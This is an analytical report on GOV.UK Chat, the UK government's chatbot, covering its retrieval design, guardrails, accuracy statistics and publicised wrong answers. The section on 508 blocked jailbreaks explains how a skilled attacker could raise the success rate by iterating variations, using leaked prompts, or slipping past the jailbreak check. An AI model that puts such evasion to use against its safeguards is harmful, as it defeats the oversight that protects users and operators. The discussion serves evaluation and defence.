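None of this reliably detects an error that everyone believes. A doctor who trusts an incorrect answer of 5 mg leaves much the same record as one who receives the right dose. Regular expert review of real answers can find such errors, but slowly. If pharmacists review 100 random answers a week and the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, they need roughly 800 answers, or eight weeks, for an 80% chance of distinguishing the rise from ordinary variation.

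For some known hazards, the hospital could look at outcomes instead. Its prescribing system could list every patient with an eGFR below 45 who received 5 mg of saxagliptin, and a pharmacist could check whether the doctor had consulted the chatbot. This would catch errors that both the doctor and the filters had missed, but only for drugs and conditions that someone had thought to include.

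## GOV.UK Chat: one system assessed from prototype to public release

GOV.UK Chat is the British government's RAG chatbot for questions about tax, benefits, visas and other public services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, has published much of the chatbot's design and some of its test results. Outsiders can see what each safeguard is for and compare these results with the mistakes that tax specialists and journalists found after the launch.

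### From prototype to launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in July 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of testing. The first three were internal and included an exercise in which officials tried to make the chatbot misbehave. A dozen users then tried it, and GDS later invited 1,000.

The prototype treated each web page as one passage, so it couldn't answer questions about pages that were too long to give to the model. Experts judged that its answers were not accurate enough for a government website. The prototype also invented a few answers, mostly when the question was ambiguous or inappropriate. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. A good reputation can therefore make readers less likely to check the source, which is the last safeguard against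 a wrong answer.

The first public pilot began in November 2024. It used GPT-4o, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) linked to it from 30 pages for businesses, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. For a second pilot in 2025, GDS put the chatbot in the GOV.UK app and switched to Anthropic's Claude. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the size of both pilots, and GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) covers the release.

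| Stage | Model | Users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website pilot, from November 2024 | GPT-4o | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| App pilot, four weeks in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 641 | 2,670 |
| Release without publicity, 26 March to 14 May 2026 | Claude | More than 7,800 | More than 15,000 |

The official launch followed on 14 May. GDS changed the model, the topics and the users between the pilots, so nobody can tell from the published results how much each change contributed to better answers.

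### The architecture as a set of safety decisions

The fullest description of the system is *GOV.UK Chat*, an official transparency record of October 2025 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), from the Government Digital Service (GDS), which is part of DSIT, explains many of the choices.

**Filtering the pages.** GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, but only about 100,000 were in the chatbot's index in October 2025. At the launch, GDS gave a figure of 80,000. A program uses metadata to exclude documents that are likely to contain personal data and some that don't suit a chatbot. The filter doesn't depend on the model's behaviour, but it also removes any useful guidance in the excluded documents. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the chatbot doesn't draw on the tax authority's (HMRC's) manuals, which may contain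 exceptions that the general guidance leaves out.

The publishing system sends every new or changed page to the index, which protects against outdated copies in the index but doesn't help when nobody maintains the live page, as with the one the Department for Business and Trade blamed for the wrong registration fee.

GDS now splits pages at their headings, which produced roughly 700,000 passages, about seven per page. The generator receives each passage with a description of the page and the headings above it. A rule and its exception stay together if the author put them in the same section, but not if the exception has its own heading.

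**Re-ranking by document type.** The retriever uses vector search, then re-ranks the results using weights for different document types. GDS reviewed every document type on GOV.UK with its content specialists to set these weights, which favour current and relevant guidance. Such weights can move a guide above an old announcement, but sections of the same guide get the same weight, even if one has the rule and another has the exception.

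**Routing the question.** A language model sorts each message by what the user wants and picks one of a fixed set of response types. It can return a greeting, decline a request for advice, or pass a genuine question to the search. After the website pilot, GDS made the chatbot ask clarifying questions, because it had sometimes failed to answer unclearly worded questions. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot is supposed to answer that part.

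Before GOV.UK Chat generates an answer, a simple program rejects any question that contains something like an email address, phone number or card number. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a language model then checks the question for attempts to jailbreak the system. After the answer is generated, another call to a language model checks it against numbered rules on matters such as personal data, illegal acts and political rhetoric.

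DSIT's record lists only one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for routing, answering and checking. If that is still the case, the checks may miss the same things the answering step misses. GDS keeps the full list of rules private, so outsiders can't tell whether any rule covers a missing condition.

These checks also slow the chatbot down, and an answer took 10.7 seconds on average. People in GDS's tests were more satisfied with faster answers. GDS is considering streaming, but would first have to redesign some of the guardrails.

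**Linking to sources.** Every answer comes with links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them. DSIT lists this under "human review", so the reviewer is the person who asked the question. Some users can't easily check the sources. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that people who navigated the Android app with an external keyboard couldn't select individual links in an answer.

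### How GDS evaluates it

GDS set six criteria for a good answer:

- **Groundedness:** it keeps strictly to the retrieved GOV.UK content.
- **Relevance and answer rate:** it addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** GOV.UK sources confirm every fact.
- **Factual completeness:** it includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** the chatbot performs consistently.
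- **Reputational safety:** the chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content that could embarrass the government.

Each change has to improve at least one of these without making another worse. GDS checks this in three ways. Automated tests, some of which use an LLM as a judge, measure both single components and the whole system. Experts read conversations and grade answers, and specialists, including the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), try to break the system. Automated monitoring of live conversations flags possible problems for people to review.

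The Government Digital Service also refuses to write fixes for particular questions, because improvements have to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. This is sensible for most errors, but it seems to rule out the prewritten replies that Stanley and Lettie recommend for high-stakes questions. A known, serious mistake might therefore remain until GDS finds a general fix.

### What 90% accuracy means

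The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, and that the chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. Many of the answers marked inaccurate answered only part of the question.

If the 90% refers only to questions that the chatbot answered, the two figures combine like this:

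| Outcome for an in-scope question | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 0.88 × 0.90 | 79% |
| Inaccurate answer | 0.88 × 0.10 | 9% |
| No answer | 1 − 0.88 | 12% |

The 90% can't be the share of all in-scope questions that got an accurate answer, because the chatbot answered only 88% of them. GDS might have counted justified refusals as accurate, but the share of in-scope questions answered inaccurately would then be 10% instead of 9%, a small difference. If all 15,000 questions from the weeks before the launch had been in scope, about 1,300 would have got inaccurate answers.

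For the app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. If the 90% figure comes from that review, its sampling error would be about two percentage points either way. The mix of questions matters more, and GDS doesn't report accuracy by topic. Bearing & Course Advisory objects in *The model is not the service* (2026) that the 90% figure doesn't show whether the errors affect trivial questions or someone's tax, benefits or visa.

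User surveys can't fill this gap. In 2023, nearly 70% of 157 respondents found the prototype useful and just under 65% were satisfied. For the app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%, apparently from only 45 responses. With so few responses, a real change could go undetected. Users may also be just as satisfied with an incomplete answer, since they don't know what is missing.

### Why 508 blocked attacks prove little

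During the two pilots, GDS recorded 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot and says its guardrails stopped them all. This is good evidence that casual jailbreak attempts rarely work. By the rule of three, though, no successes in 508 attempts is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6% per attempt. At a rate of 0.5%, someone who made 500 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

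A skilled attacker's chances could be much better than that, because they would study how the chatbot responds, keep what works, and perhaps have a program generate variations, instead of trying 500 typical attacks. *GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2024) acknowledges that GDS's own testers got harmful output from an earlier version. Testers also found that knowing the system's prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage, so GDS publishes most of the code but not the prompts. The pilot users presumably didn't have the prompts, so their failed attacks don't show what would happen if the prompts leaked.

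The count may also be incomplete, because GDS hasn't explained how it identified the 508 attempts. If it relied on its own jailbreak check, it might have missed attacks that fooled the check. AISI and separate security testers found the chatbot resilient overall, but both warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail.

A successful attack should do limited damage for now. The index holds public guidance, and the chatbot can't change anyone's records or make payments, so the most likely result is a screenshot of an embarrassing answer. GDS is experimenting with agents that would carry out tasks for users, and jailbreaking one of those could do more harm.

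### The tax-free childcare answer

The first public controversy was over the chatbot's answers to ordinary questions. Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer who founded the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked it several for The Times, including whether a £1,000 pay rise from £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the chatbot replied that he would still be eligible because "the scheme does not have an upper income limit".

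A parent does lose the support if their adjusted net income, which is taxable income less certain reliefs such as pension contributions, is over £100,000 (AJ Bell). A rise from £99,000 to exactly £100,000 wouldn't cross the limit, so the chatbot's conclusion may have been right for someone with no other income, but the reason it gave was false. The scheme is worth up to £2,000 a year for each child, or £4,000 for a disabled child, according to HMRC. A parent of two who believed there was no limit and later accepted a salary of £101,000 could lose £4,000 a year.

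Accounts of the wording differ. Bearing & Course Advisory paraphrases the reply as saying that the scheme had no upper limit "affecting them at that level". That would be much closer to the truth, though it still wouldn't tell a parent where the limit was.

#### Five possible causes

**The filter may have excluded the page that states the limit.** This is unlikely, because HMRC sends parents to GOV.UK to check whether they qualify, and GDS says the chatbot has been particularly helpful with childcare support. But neither fact proves that the passage with the limit was in the index.

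**An outdated page** is the possible cause that published evidence comes closest to ruling out. The limit has been £100,000 since 2017, so a page from the last few years would have given the right figure.

**The retriever missed the exception.** The section containing the limit may have ranked below the cut-off. The generator would then have had no information about an upper limit, and would have treated that absence as proof that none existed. Some models made the same mistake in the Minecraft test when they answered that copper horse armour did not exist. If the retriever did miss the limit, both it and the generator would need fixing.

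**The generator misread the passage.** It may have received the limit and correctly worked out that £100,000 isn't over £100,000, but expressed this badly. It could also have confused the scheme with another kind of childcare support.

The chatbot needed to know Neidle's adjusted net income but, according to Bearing & Course Advisory, didn't ask for it. That explains why the answer ignored his other income, but not why it denied that there was a limit.

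A replay could separate these explanations. GDS keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses for 12 months, so it should have a record of the exchange until May 2027. It also has a frozen copy of a search index for testing, as Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat* mentions, though a fair replay would need the index as it stood in May 2026. The investigation could go as follows:

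1. Search the index for a passage that states the £100,000 limit. If there is none, the page was missing.
2. If the passage is there, check whether the generator received it. If not, the retriever missed it.
3. Add the missing passage by hand and ask again, several times, because answers vary. If the chatbot still denies the limit, the generator is also at fault.
4. If the generator had the passage all along, repeat the question with the limit worded more plainly.
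5. Repeat the original question with the person's adjusted net income included. If only this version gets a good answer, a clarifying question would have helped.

Neidle could have narrowed the possibilities himself by publishing the links below the answer. The links would have shown which pages the chatbot used, but not which sections.

#### The government's reply

National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot* reports that DSIT disputed the criticism and said the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions. That is defensible on the narrow question of his eligibility. The reason LBC quotes is much harder to defend, because it would fail GDS's own criteria for accuracy and completeness.

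The minister for digital government, Ian Murray, also said the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS has not published a test of helpline staff on the same questions to support this claim. Staff could also ask about other income before answering, or pass a difficult case to a specialist.

### Other tests after the launch

One answer can't show how often such mistakes happen, but others soon found similar ones. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a charity initiative, asked the chatbot a range of common tax questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot gave a full and correct answer about declaring £5,000 of bank interest, but wrongly said that no capital gains tax would arise when someone gives a house to their sister. The tax authority generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may be due.

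A third question was whether a person with a pension of £33,000 had to repay their winter fuel payment. The answer began with a confident "No". The user also needed to check whether their total income was above the £35,000 threshold, but this advice appeared further down, so a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed it.

LITRG found the chatbot less accurate on tax than GDS's overall figure of 90%, though it stresses that its sample was small. Both findings could be right. For example, if 30% of questions were about tax and the chatbot answered 80% of those accurately, it would still average 90% by answering about 94% of the rest accurately. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, so GDS should publish a separate figure for it.

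The consumer organisation Which? found an omission that is easier to trace. Its reporter asked about tax on rental income, and the answer was largely correct but left out the new digital reporting rules for landlords who earn more than £50,000. When she asked about those rules directly, the chatbot explained them in detail. The guidance was available, so the fault lay either in the search or in how the chatbot generated its answer. The chatbot may have omitted the childcare limit in the same way.

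She also asked how to reduce inheritance tax. The chatbot declined twice, and on the third attempt told her that its response hadn't met the content guidelines. The router had probably treated the first two attempts as requests for advice, while the guardrail after generation stopped the answer to the third. Rewording the question didn't help, although official guidance on how the tax works could have answered part of it. People like her are among the 12% who get no answer.

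Users bear most of the cost of a wrong answer. Which? says users still have to pay any tax due, and possibly a penalty. HMRC can be bound by its incorrect advice if relying on it was reasonable, but the app's repeated warnings make that difficult to argue. Jake Moffatt was in a stronger position against Air Canada, since the decision in his case mentions no such warning.

### How general chatbots compare

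People who don't use GOV.UK Chat may ask a general chatbot instead. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, and its partners tested how much general models know about government services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes their set of 22,066 questions and answers, based on 2,781 GOV.UK pages. A Qwen model wrote them in the style of Reddit users asking for advice, varying the users' age, education, income and region. The researchers graded 11 models on factual accuracy, abstention and answer length.

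The models were often right, but their accuracy varied widely from question to question, and they seldom abstained. Some gave long answers that buried the useful part. When the researchers made them answer more briefly, accuracy fell. A few of the errors could have cost people money or caused needless worry:

- Llama 3.1 8B told a parent that adding an ex-partner's name to a birth certificate required a court order.
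- Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.
- The same model gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines the return it has to file and when.

GOV.UK Chat has some clear advantages over such models because it searches current guidance, links to it, and leaves some questions unanswered instead of guessing. Full Fact found that general chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. GOV.UK Chat's index updates with each publication, which should help to prevent this. But in both Full Fact's tax deadline example and the childcare example, the model answered before it had a fact that could change the answer.

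GDS says its chatbot scores higher than widely used AI assistants on government questions, but it hasn't published the scores or the questions. GDS could run GOV.UK Chat on the public benchmark, but the result would need careful interpretation. Qwen wrote each expected answer from a single page, so a chatbot's answer could match it and still omit a condition from another page. Only three people checked the benchmark's quality, on a sample of 100 pairs, and Majithia and colleagues warn that the expected answers will become outdated as policies change.
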